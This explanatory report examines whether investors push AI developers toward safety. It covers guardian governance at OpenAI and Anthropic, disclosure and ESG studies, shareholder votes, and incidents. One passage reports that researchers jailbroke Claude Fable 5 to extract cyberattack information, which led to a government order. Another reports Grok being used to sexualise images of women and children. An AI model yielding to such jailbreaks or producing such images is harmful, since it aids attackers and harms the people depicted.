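Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, argue that preventing investors from controlling OpenAI and Anthropic can backfire, although many people who worry about AI safety consider it an advantage. They use the term "guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a social mission. They know of only three companies that have combined guardians with investors whose interests clearly conflict with the mission: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

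When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let a largely independent board protect the brand's social mission. The two sides settled their disagreements privately for about two decades. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever did the opposite of what the board wanted and gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely.

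Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and think it happened again at OpenAI. The directors' attempt to remove Altman nearly destroyed the investors' stake. Altman returned, and most of the directors left. Senior staff with a reputation for caution eventually left too, and some of them founded competing companies.

Fried and Reiter point to incentives. A company can pay a manager for higher profits, but it cannot easily write a contract that rewards someone for benefiting humanity. If investors cannot dismiss the guardians either, nothing stops the guardians from acting recklessly or misjudging the consequences. Fried and Reiter add that restraint at one or two developers might achieve little, because competitors would take the profitable work those developers refused.

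Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic less risky because, before it listed, a large enough majority of its stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They call this a "kill switch" and accept its drawback, which is that trustees who fear dismissal may do too little for the mission. Their paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. If so, insiders now hold the most important check on the trustees. They may be more committed to the mission than outside investors, but they also have a great deal of money at stake.

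There are good reasons to doubt that OpenAI fits the argument. The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded in 2024 that the previous board had lost trust in him, but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors' motives are uncertain. If safety was not the reason, the episode shows that an unaccountable board can handle a dismissal badly, but not that pursuing a safety mission is dangerous. Investors also did very well in the end, as OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued it at $852 billion, almost ten times the valuation at which Thrive had been about to invest.

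A "kill switch" allowing investors to dismiss the directors would not have helped OpenAI's mission. If investors had had that power in November 2023, they would probably have used it within days and reinstated Altman. The result would have been much the same as what actually happened, with less risk to investors' money.

Other scholars have the opposite worry, that guardians will usually give way to investors, founders and employees who own shares. The events of 2023 fit this criticism at least as well, because the directors gave in after five days. Mowshowitz has a related concern about Anthropic's trust, which he thinks looks well suited to overseeing a company but not designed for AI safety.

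Fried and Reiter's evidence is also limited to two failures, and the one at Ben & Jerry's followed two decades of relative peace. The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The two cases show that guardians can make things worse, but not how often they would.

Roberto Tallarita, also of Harvard, by contrast concluded soon after Altman's return that corporate governance, however inventive, cannot permanently replace public regulation of catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda. OpenAI's reorganisation gives his view some support. SoftBank's money helped to remove the cap on profits, but two state attorneys general insisted that the nonprofit stay in control and that its safety committee keep the power to halt a release.

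## What investors can see of AI safety and whether prices respond

Shareholders who can't outvote a founder or a trust can still sell their shares, and managers who own a lot of stock care about its price. But selling can favour careful developers only if investors can tell which developers are careful. The best evidence that informing investors makes companies safer comes from American mines.

### Safety records in mining companies' reports

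The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires mine owners that report to the SEC to include their safety citations and injuries in their annual and quarterly reports. When an inspector issues an "imminent danger order" for a particularly serious breach, the owner must also announce it in a Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between regular reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, already published the same records on its website.

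Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, used this duplication to measure what happens when known facts also appear in financial reports. They compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners don't. The same agency inspected both groups, so a general tightening of inspections should not have produced a difference between them. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, which gives the working paper's figures, reports that the rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9% relative to privately held mines. Owners therefore seem to have changed how their mines operated instead of just recording fewer accidents.

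Investors reacted too. Mutual funds' ownership fell more than twice as much when a company announced an imminent danger order in an 8-K as when the order appeared only on the agency's website. The median share price reaction to a citation was 1.4 percentage points worse if the company also filed an 8-K. An early draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put the average loss after a company announced an imminent danger order at 0.39%, or about $20 million for a company worth $5 billion.

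Some of the improvement may have another cause. Three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 men at a West Virginia mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. The explosion may have made boards and insurers more cautious about listed mine owners in particular.

Federal inspectors visit every mine and record violations and injuries in standard categories, so an investor can compare two coal companies. No American agency inspects AI developers and publishes the results in this way. A rule that only copied existing public records into financial reports would therefore give investors much less information about AI developers than about mining companies.

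### What AI companies tell investors

Publicly traded American companies must describe their material risks in an annual report and update them each quarter. In 2023, 12% of companies in the S&P 500 named AI as a material risk, and by 2025, 72% did. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these warnings cover the harm that AI systems later cause.

They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or used the systems involved. With the help of language models, whose labels they checked against a human's, they sorted both the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security flaws. For 1,901 incidents, they could compare what a company disclosed before the incident with what it disclosed in its next report:

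| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and successful attacks on a system. They did so for only 2% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation, damage to the information people share, and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Neither of the Alphabet annual reports the researchers checked warned of this type of risk.

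The 2% figure depends partly on how finely the risks are divided. With seven broad categories instead of 24, the share of social system harms that companies had not disclosed fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counted as a warning about damage to public debate. The share for system failures stayed at 33%, so the gap between the two kinds of risk is real, but its size is uncertain.

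Investors may learn very little even from the risks that companies disclose. In a sample of matched incidents, nearly half of the warnings were general sentences about all of the company's AI. Alphabet wrote that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies", which does little to help investors judge whether Gemini is safer than a rival. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Tesla described accidents involving its driver assistance in some detail, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the risks of people relying too much on their chatbots or using them unsafely. These are among the risks most relevant to manipulative products.

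Disclosure has improved quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had not disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, though it was still 96% for social system harms since 2024. But companies were mostly not responding to their own failures. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, 94% of them in 2023 or later. Only 6% followed an incident of the same type at that company in the previous year. Most companies probably added warnings because ChatGPT had drawn attention to AI. A long list of disclosed risks is therefore poor evidence of whether a developer is careful.

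The study also leaves out companies that do not report to the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

### Why the materiality test leaves harms out

A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a security. Harm to other people is therefore material only if it may also cost the company money. Someone whom an AI hiring tool rejects because of her race can sue, but if false AI-generated news misleads a million voters, none of them has an obvious claim against the developer. American law also largely shields online platforms from liability for what other people post, which may help explain why companies failed to disclose the relevant risk for 42% of incidents involving fraud, scams or manipulation.

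Materiality also depends on a company's size. In 2021 a court approved a $650 million settlement over Facebook's use of face recognition in Illinois, about half a percent of the company's revenue that year. Most AI incidents cost far less. Amazon had warned of the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72.

Liability rules also encourage vague language. Private investors generally can't sue a company for fraud just for saying nothing about a risk, but they may have a case if it called a danger hypothetical after it had already materialised. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges of this kind. Lawyers therefore have reason to choose their words carefully but little reason to volunteer details of a particular failure.

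Governments can make a harm material by attaching a cost to it. The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) finds that large European companies have disclosed more AI risks since 2023 as EU rules have made AI governance a foreseeable compliance risk. Fines for prohibited practices under the EU's AI Act can reach 7% of worldwide revenue, or $28 billion for a company with revenue of $400 billion.

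Better incident reporting would help with some of the rest. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define material AI incidents, such as systematic model failures, and treat them like serious cyberattacks, which companies must report on Form 8-K within four days. This would tell investors more about failures that threaten profits, but Alphabet still would not have to report the traffic that Turkish newspapers lost.

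Allmendinger and colleagues favour "double materiality", which would also require companies to disclose serious harm to others even if it never affected their finances. European sustainability reporting standards already follow this principle, but none of their ten topics deals specifically with AI.

### What an ESG rating can reveal

Many investors rely on ESG ratings instead of reading hundreds of filings. Raters combine scores on subjects such as carbon emissions, working conditions and board structure. The index provider MSCI includes a score for privacy and data security in the social part of its rating. This overlaps with AI safety, but a company can protect its customers' data well and still release a model that helps criminals.

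An overall score would hide much of the difference in model safety between developers, even if a rater measured safety perfectly. If safety made up a tenth of a ten-point score, a developer that went from the worst possible safety conduct to the best would gain only one point. A careless competitor could gain as much by buying cleaner electricity and improving its board.

Raters also disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the overall scores of six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54, with pairs ranging from 0.38 to 0.71. It attributed 56% of the disagreement to raters measuring the same quality differently, 38% to their choosing different qualities to measure and 6% to their weighting them differently. Raters would probably disagree even more about model safety, because it has no unit comparable to tons of carbon. Published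 results from outside safety audits would at least give them the same evidence.

Anthropic's listing shows that the word "risk" can be ambiguous. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic labeled ‘high risk’ as investors’ concerns rise pre-IPO*, reported the day before trading began that researchers and investors were worried about ESG risks in the company's business model and finances, on top of existing concerns about its governance and transparency. These worries are mainly about what could happen to shareholders, and a company can prompt them while having a good safety record compared with other developers. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, gave Anthropic the best overall grade of the seven developers it assessed, though only a C+.

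The shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day despite the "high risk" label. A fund that excluded every company with such a label might avoid Anthropic because of its spending commitments and keep a profitable competitor that tested its models less. That competitor would then have no reason to test more.

### Do investors penalise careless users of AI?

Some evidence suggests that ESG ratings capture something investors care about in companies that use AI. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied American share prices around the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They excluded technology companies to focus on businesses that adopt AI, not those that develop it.

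Over about two weeks, companies in the lowest fifth of MSCI scores returned 2.9 percentage points less than expected, while those in the top fifth returned about one point more. The link between ratings and returns was much stronger at companies with more exposure to AI, and it came mainly from the social scores, especially those for privacy and data security. Options that pay out after a steep fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for companies with weak social scores. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not differ between high- and low-rated companies. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors began to require a higher return from companies that might handle AI badly.

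The date is a problem for this study because, on the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chairman of the Federal Reserve signalled that interest rate rises would slow, and the S&P 500 rose by about 3%. Also, few people knew yet how important ChatGPT would be. The stronger effect at companies exposed to AI makes interest rates a less likely explanation, but those companies may have differed in other ways. Ceccarelli and Wang found a similar pattern when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a year later, an event that press reports at the time linked to disagreements over safety.

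Among companies exposed to AI, buying those with low ratings and betting against those with high ratings would have earned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang consider this consistent with a reward for bearing AI risk, but the gain, roughly 25% a year, is far too large for that. A 4% fall in a share price, at a duration of 20, implies that investors require only about 0.2 percentage points more a year. Most of the gain was probably luck or good news that investors had not expected.

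If investors require even a slightly higher return from companies that handle AI badly, a bank or retailer has a reason to ask its AI supplier for safeguards. Investors might therefore influence developers through their customers. This would not show whether investors also penalise developers directly.

### Which kinds of AI risk are priced?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for a different effect: higher average returns for investors who hold shares more exposed to AI risks. Economists call a risk "priced" if it has this effect. Only risks that affect many companies at once should be priced, because an investor with shares in 500 companies will hardly notice if a single developer's chatbot harms its users.

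Shen measured AI risk through news coverage, in several steps:

- She started with about 387,000 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both an AI term and a risk term.
- A statistical model grouped words that tended to appear together into 18 topics, of which 14 had enough to do with harm from AI.
- She compared the wording of these topics with the seven categories of risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from earlier frameworks.
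- For each category that matched, she calculated how much coverage there was each day beyond what recent days would have predicted.
- She then measured how closely each share's returns had followed these surprises, and whether the more exposed shares earned more in the following month.

Only four categories matched any topic: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Of these, only misinformation was reliably priced. The 20% of shares most exposed to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% more a month (6% to 7% a year) than the 20% least exposed, after adjustment for other known influences on returns. The unadjusted difference, 0.43% a month, was not statistically significant.

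Despite its name, the misinformation measure is largely about politics. It comes from a single topic covering elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, and it peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI. Shen therefore interprets a sudden rise in it as a sign that AI policy has become clearer. Exposed shares do well when the rules become clearer and badly when they are uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The exposed companies also tended to grow their assets faster, which fits this explanation because a company building a lot has more to lose from uncertain rules.

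The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Shen had no separate measure of how clear AI policy was. Daily surprises in the misinformation measure were almost unrelated to changes in a standard index of economic policy uncertainty, though that index covers all economic policy. The companies' exposure was also unstable. In the month after Shen sorted the shares, the exposure of the top and bottom fifths was only about 5% as strong as before. It is hard to see how investors could have demanded a premium for something that changed so quickly.

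Two of the three missing categories are the ones most relevant to AI developers. "AI system safety, failures and limitations" covers unreliable models and severe system failures, and "human–computer interaction" covers overreliance and loss of human agency. Neither was similar enough to any of the 14 topics, so Shen could not test whether investors price them. The newspaper did report on these subjects, with articles on a Bing chatbot's unhinged responses and a leading researcher's fear of human extinction, but the model apparently spread such stories across other topics.

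Even a proper test that found no premium would not prove that investors ignore safety. If they expect a careless developer to lose $10 billion in lawsuits, they should value it at about $10 billion less. Its shares would then earn normal returns from the lower price. To find this penalty, researchers have to look at how a company's share price changes when investors learn about a failure.

### Share prices after AI incidents

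Share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of AI risk, according to Allmendinger and colleagues' summary of *Artificial intelligence: Problems and bias* (Jiang, Neyland and colleagues, 2026). Investors may have allowed for the risk beforehand, but company size could also explain the result. In Allmendinger and colleagues' data, eight companies account for 87% of the incidents involving a disclosed type of risk. They include giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and a single incident is unlikely to change the value of companies that large by much.

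If early disclosure softens the reaction, companies have a reason to warn investors about more risks. They may also have less reason to prevent incidents, because a general warning costs much less than a safer product.

Some estimates of the losses are not credible enough to guide policy. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) found an average short-term loss of 21%, but it studied only five American companies, and one that was already in trouble could account for much of the average. Research on cyberattacks is another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* (Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues) found that losses after attacks between 2012 and 2022 were no longer statistically significant after correction for biases in the usual method.

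Event studies can also miss a real effect. They often adjust for the returns of a company's industry as well as the whole market, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*. Suppose a dangerous failure at one developer makes investors expect stricter laws for all developers. If that developer's shares fall by 5% and its competitors' by 3%, the study might attribute a fall of only about 2% to the failure. Each developer would also have less reason to be careful, since its competitors would bear some of the losses from its mistakes.

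Investors may also react strongly to a failure that harms nobody. In February 2023 an advertisement for Google's Bard chatbot contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft in AI. A manager could reasonably have concluded that Google needed to release better products faster.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

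A more serious case came in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. Three days later the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using them. Anthropic had no immediate way to apply this rule, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order* reported. Its other models remained available. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

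The order reportedly followed conversations between Amazon and the White House about researchers who said they had got Fable 5 to provide information useful for cyberattacks. According to *All the news about Anthropic's new AI fight with the White House*, Anthropic complied but objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" (a way around the model's safeguards) did not justify recalling a commercial model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* covered a letter in which more than 50 security leaders also opposed the restrictions, arguing that the order would make it harder for defenders to find and fix software flaws.

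If the reports about Amazon are right, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders helped cause the withdrawal by talking to officials, without selling shares or casting a vote. Amazon also buys and sells AI services, so its motives may have had little to do with being an investor.

Investors had two possible reasons to value Anthropic less that month. The jailbreak suggested that its safeguards were weaker than they had thought, and the order showed that the government could stop it from selling its best products. Daily share prices might have separated the two, but Anthropic did not list until November. If investors were reacting to the danger, the price should have fallen at the news of the jailbreak and stayed down until Anthropic fixed the problem, whereas if they were reacting to regulation, it should have fallen when the order came and largely recovered when the government lifted it. Buyers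 and sellers of private shares negotiate prices over days or weeks, so no one could reliably match a change in Anthropic's valuation that summer to either event. Other news, including its confidential June filing for a public listing, would also have affected the price.

The lost sales were probably too small to matter much. Anthropic's third-quarter figures imply second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have brought in a quarter of that, and no customer switched to an older Claude model, Anthropic lost about $600 million, less than 0.1% of its $1.3 trillion valuation in November. A large fall in value in June would therefore have made sense only if investors expected more such orders, or feared that customers would stop relying on a supplier whose models could suddenly become unavailable.

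By November, investors were eager to buy Anthropic's new shares, so either the jailbreak no longer worried them or the company's rapid growth mattered more. The episode therefore probably did no lasting damage to the company's ability to raise money.

Fear of regulation could still make a developer safer if better safeguards were the surest way to avoid an order. But this order restricted access by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide for affected companies by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer with such a check might keep its American customers during the next such order, even if its model were just as easy to jailbreak.

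## What investors have asked of AI companies and what followed

There is little sign that share prices reward AI developers for being careful, so investors who want safer conduct have had to ask for it. They have mostly asked Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, whose shareholders can put proposals to a vote. OpenAI is still private, and SpaceX and Anthropic listed too recently to have faced any proposals.

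### Proposals on safety, misuse and manipulation

American companies put far fewer environmental and social shareholder proposals to a vote in 2025 than in 2024, but the number about AI did not fall, according to Hong's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*. Glass Lewis, which advises funds on how to vote, reports in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that the number of proposals about AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

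The table lists the main proposals that did not concern energy or climate. Independent support excludes insiders' votes and is estimated because companies do not publish results by share class. The last column lists changes on the same subject, whether or not the proposal caused them.

| Company and year | Request | Total support | Independent support | Change by the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
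| Alphabet, 2025 | Assess how AI-targeted advertising affects human rights | 14.3% | 37.7% | None known |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on human rights checks in conflict zones | 4.5% | About 14% | None known |
| Alphabet, 2025 and 2026 | Report on outside data used to train AI | 12.3%, then 12.2% | 37.6% in 2026 | None known |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% | None known |
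| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on misuse of customer data, including by governments | 6.0% | 18.5% | None known |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | 11.5% | Created a risk committee in October 2025 |
| Meta, 2025 and 2026 | Report on outside data used to train AI | 9.9%, then 10.2% | 32.9% in 2026 | None known |
| Meta, 2026 | Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | None known |
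| Meta, 2026 | Study linking executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% | None known |
| Amazon, 2026 | Set up a workers' advisory council on AI | 0.001% | Similar | None known |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Report on whether its human rights checks work | Over 26% | Similar | Cut off some services before the vote and published a summary of its review afterwards |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Assess human rights risks of data centres in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere | Over 27% | Similar | None known |

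The 2026 estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that all ten-vote shares were voted with the board. *Meta AGM Results* makes the equivalent estimate for Meta by removing Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The advertising figures come from *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, by Makinde and Lee, who work for SHARE, the Canadian nonprofit that filed the proposal. The conflict zone estimate applies the Alphabet method to vote counts from Equibles, using the 2026 number of ten-vote shares. Amazon and Microsoft have one vote per share, so their totals are already close to independent support.

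Most of these investors asked for a report. None of the proposals in the table would have required a company to test its models for dangerous abilities, let outsiders test them, or delay a release. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would respond to a request for stricter safety testing.

The proposals at Alphabet and Meta would have failed even without the founders' votes, with support ranging from 11% to 38%. In 2026, the most popular AI proposal among independent shareholders at both companies came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group concerned about improper use of outside data.

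Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Some of the latest fall comes from new, unpopular requests, since support for repeated ones barely changed. But investors' interest in misinformation has clearly declined. A request for a report on the subject won 45.7% of independent votes at Alphabet in 2024, according to Makinde and Lee, compared with 28.6% for a similar request in 2026.

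Founders' votes also make it harder for shareholders to resubmit a proposal. Under Rule 14a-8, a company can exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the subject twice in five years and support was below 15% in the most recent vote. Insiders' votes are included in that percentage. Alphabet and Meta could therefore leave the training data proposal off their ballots in 2027, although at least 30% of independent votes supported it at each company.

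Amazon has been the most active in excluding proposals. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve, and four of them still reached a vote after the SEC's staff reviewed its requests. In 2026, without that review, it tried to exclude seven, and none reached a vote. Some investors held the directors on its nominating committee responsible, as PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* shows, but shareholders re-elected the whole board.

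The largest American investors have not said when they would vote against a company over AI. None of the 25 largest asset managers or 25 largest public pension funds mentions AI in its voting policy, according to *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) by Majority Action, a group that campaigns for such votes. The smaller pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont do mention it, but they may oppose directors only after poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. The British pension manager Railpen may oppose a director if weak oversight of AI has had an "egregious social impact", even if shareholders have lost nothing.

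### Energy and climate proposals

Many AI proposals are about the electricity and water that data centres use:

| Request | Company | Support in 2025 | Support in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explain how climate goals fit with data centre growth | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| Same | Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.3% (22.6% independent) |
| Same | Meta | No comparable vote | 6.9% (22.3% independent) |
| Report on water use and AI | Alphabet | No comparable vote | 1.5% (4.6% independent) |

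All three companies replied that they already disclose enough about the climate. Kelly Poole of the shareholder group As You Sow told Insurance Journal (2026) that the ultimate aim is to get more clean energy built to power AI. A company could grant that request in full and still release an untested model. Counting these votes with the others would therefore overstate how much investors have pressed for safer AI.

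### The vote on government use of Google's AI

The best-known proposal of 2026 concerned what governments do with Google's cloud and AI services. Zevin Asset Management (2026), which filed it for two clients, asked Alphabet's board to report on gaps in how the company controls customers' and users' data. The report would have explained how those gaps could help governments with "surveillance, censorship, profiling, and targeting" and recommended ways to reduce the risk.

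The investors' proposal suggested that Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, might not fit Alphabet's own principles on data. Investors became more worried in 2025, when Google dropped its pledge not to pursue AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance and promised instead to develop AI "responsibly" and within the law. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether it would intervene if it found misuse.

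*World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 40 investors joined the coalition. Together they managed $1.15 trillion, but they directly held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. They asked to meet with management after Alphabet opposed the proposal.

Just before the vote, Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a much larger investor, sided with them. The fund's ethical divestment was on pause, but it could still vote. NBIM, which manages the fund, explained that it considers supporting well-founded proposals when a company's disclosure does not meet its needs as a financial investor. It also backed the proposal on misinformation but opposed those on training data, the audit committee, water and climate.

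Alphabet's board recommended a vote against the proposal. According to Nolan, it called the company's data safeguards "robust" and "multi-layered", and argued that Alphabet already published enough for investors to judge them. The Anti-Defamation League and JLens, an investment adviser that promotes Jewish values, also opposed the proposal because they thought it singled out Israel.

On 5 June 2026 shareholders cast 744 million votes for the proposal and 11.6 billion against. Without the insiders' 8.4 billion votes, the proposal would still have lost by more than four to one. The Norwegian fund also voted to re-elect all ten directors, so it did not penalise the board for refusing.

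A similar request can win much more support from shareholders. At Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and armies, 56% of independent votes were for a human rights assessment, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Government work is a much larger part of Palantir's business, which may have made the risk seem more important to its investors.

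### What the companies changed

Microsoft made the most substantial change on a subject that shareholders had raised. Employees had warned since 2024 about how the Israeli military used Microsoft's services, but the company did not identify the misuse in its first review. Sixty shareholders then filed a proposal to ask whether Microsoft's human rights checks worked. In August 2025 journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft began a second review and cut off some services to the unit in September, more than two months before shareholders voted.

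The reporting was very probably the immediate cause, since it supplied facts that the company had missed or not acted on. Investors may have had more influence over what Microsoft published afterwards. In June 2026, six months after the proposal won over 26% of votes, Microsoft released a summary of the second review. The investors complain that the summary does not explain the methods used or whether the military used the data to choose targets in Gaza. They have filed the proposal again, backed by more than $300 million of shares, up from $80 million, and shareholders will vote on 8 December 2026.

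Microsoft has also agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, even as the SEC moves to end federal oversight, according to Holloway (2026) in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*.

Alphabet's new risk committee is a less convincing success, because investors probably obtained it through an antitrust lawsuit rather than a vote about AI. The company cited the committee when it opposed the proposal to make its audit committee responsible for AI, and *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this as the only case in which a proposal might have influenced the company. But Alphabet had already agreed to create a committee on risk and compliance to settle a lawsuit by shareholders over antitrust violations.

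Smaller companies have been more willing to agree to requests. SHARE says its private engagement contributed to a decision by Open Text, a Canadian software company, to make its audit committee explicitly responsible for AI risks. The engagement also helped persuade Open Text and two other software companies to strengthen their human rights commitments on AI. In 2024 Disney and Comcast reached agreements with the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, which then withdrew its proposals for reports on how the two companies use AI.

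SHARE is describing its own work, and nobody knows how many of these companies would have acted anyway. The changes also resemble the climate commitments in Heeb and Kölbel's experiment, because a board can easily rewrite a committee's charter. It is unknown whether engineers at these companies then built or used AI differently.

### Chatbots and children at Meta

Investors pressed Meta about child safety before they pressed any company about AI. Proxy Impact, a shareholder advocacy firm, has brought child safety proposals at the company since 2020, when the main concern was sexual exploitation on Facebook. Three years later, most American states sued Meta over harm to young users.

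Journalists and regulators, rather than investors, led the scrutiny of chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. In September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they assess chatbots' effects on children. Meta announced new parental controls in October. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, days before New Mexico's child safety lawsuit against the company went to trial.

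Shareholders first voted on chatbots on 27 May 2026, when they considered a request for an assessment of data protection. Such an assessment would help with privacy but not necessarily with a chatbot that encourages dependence. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) records 328 million votes for the request and 4.6 billion against.

At the same meeting, Proxy Impact's *Report on the Feasibility of Linking Child Safety Improvements to Executive Compensation* (2026) also asked the board to study whether executives' pay could depend partly on improvements in child safety. Executives might otherwise earn more by keeping children online for longer, a problem that the asset manager's requests and New York's campaign did not address. But the proposal won only half as many votes as the chatbot proposal.

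The investors who supported the pay proposal relied heavily on earlier government action to argue that child safety affects Meta's long-term value. Their statement in PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta* cites possible European fines of 6% of worldwide revenue, Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, and restrictions that nine countries and 12 American states had passed or were considering. In this case, the investors were responding to regulation rather than prompting it.

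Private meetings with investors may have had some influence that is not visible in the votes. Quartr's *Meta Platforms (META) Proxy filing summary* reports that the company met more than 50 shareholders, who held 40% of its shares, and that youth safety was among the subjects discussed. However, the timing of Meta's changes to its chatbots fits pressure from journalists, regulators and the approaching trial much better than pressure from investors.

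### Sexualised images made with Grok

The sequence was similar at xAI, but investors were then putting in new money. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people on the social network X used xAI's Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. On 6 January xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including the fund manager Fidelity and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

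Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok a few days later, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January. On 14 January California's attorney general opened one too, and X announced its main restriction, saying it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A woman whose pictures users had altered sued xAI the next day.

Investors must have negotiated most of the terms of the $20 billion investment before the scandal, so it does not prove that they were indifferent to the images. Tesla has less of an excuse, because it agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI on 16 January, when the scandal was already international news. But Elon Musk runs both companies, so Tesla's decision is a poor guide to what an independent investor would have done.

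Investors do not appear to have organised a campaign over the images. Since xAI was private, its shareholders could not use Rule 14a-8 to put a proposal on a public ballot. Investors in the new round could have made their money conditional on safeguards, but none is known to have done so. The scandal did not prevent SpaceX, which had by then bought xAI, from holding a large public offering in June.

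### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Investors can disagree about whether restraint is worth its cost. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the government designated the company a "supply-chain risk", which could force businesses that work with the department to stop using Claude. The State and Treasury departments also said they would stop using it.

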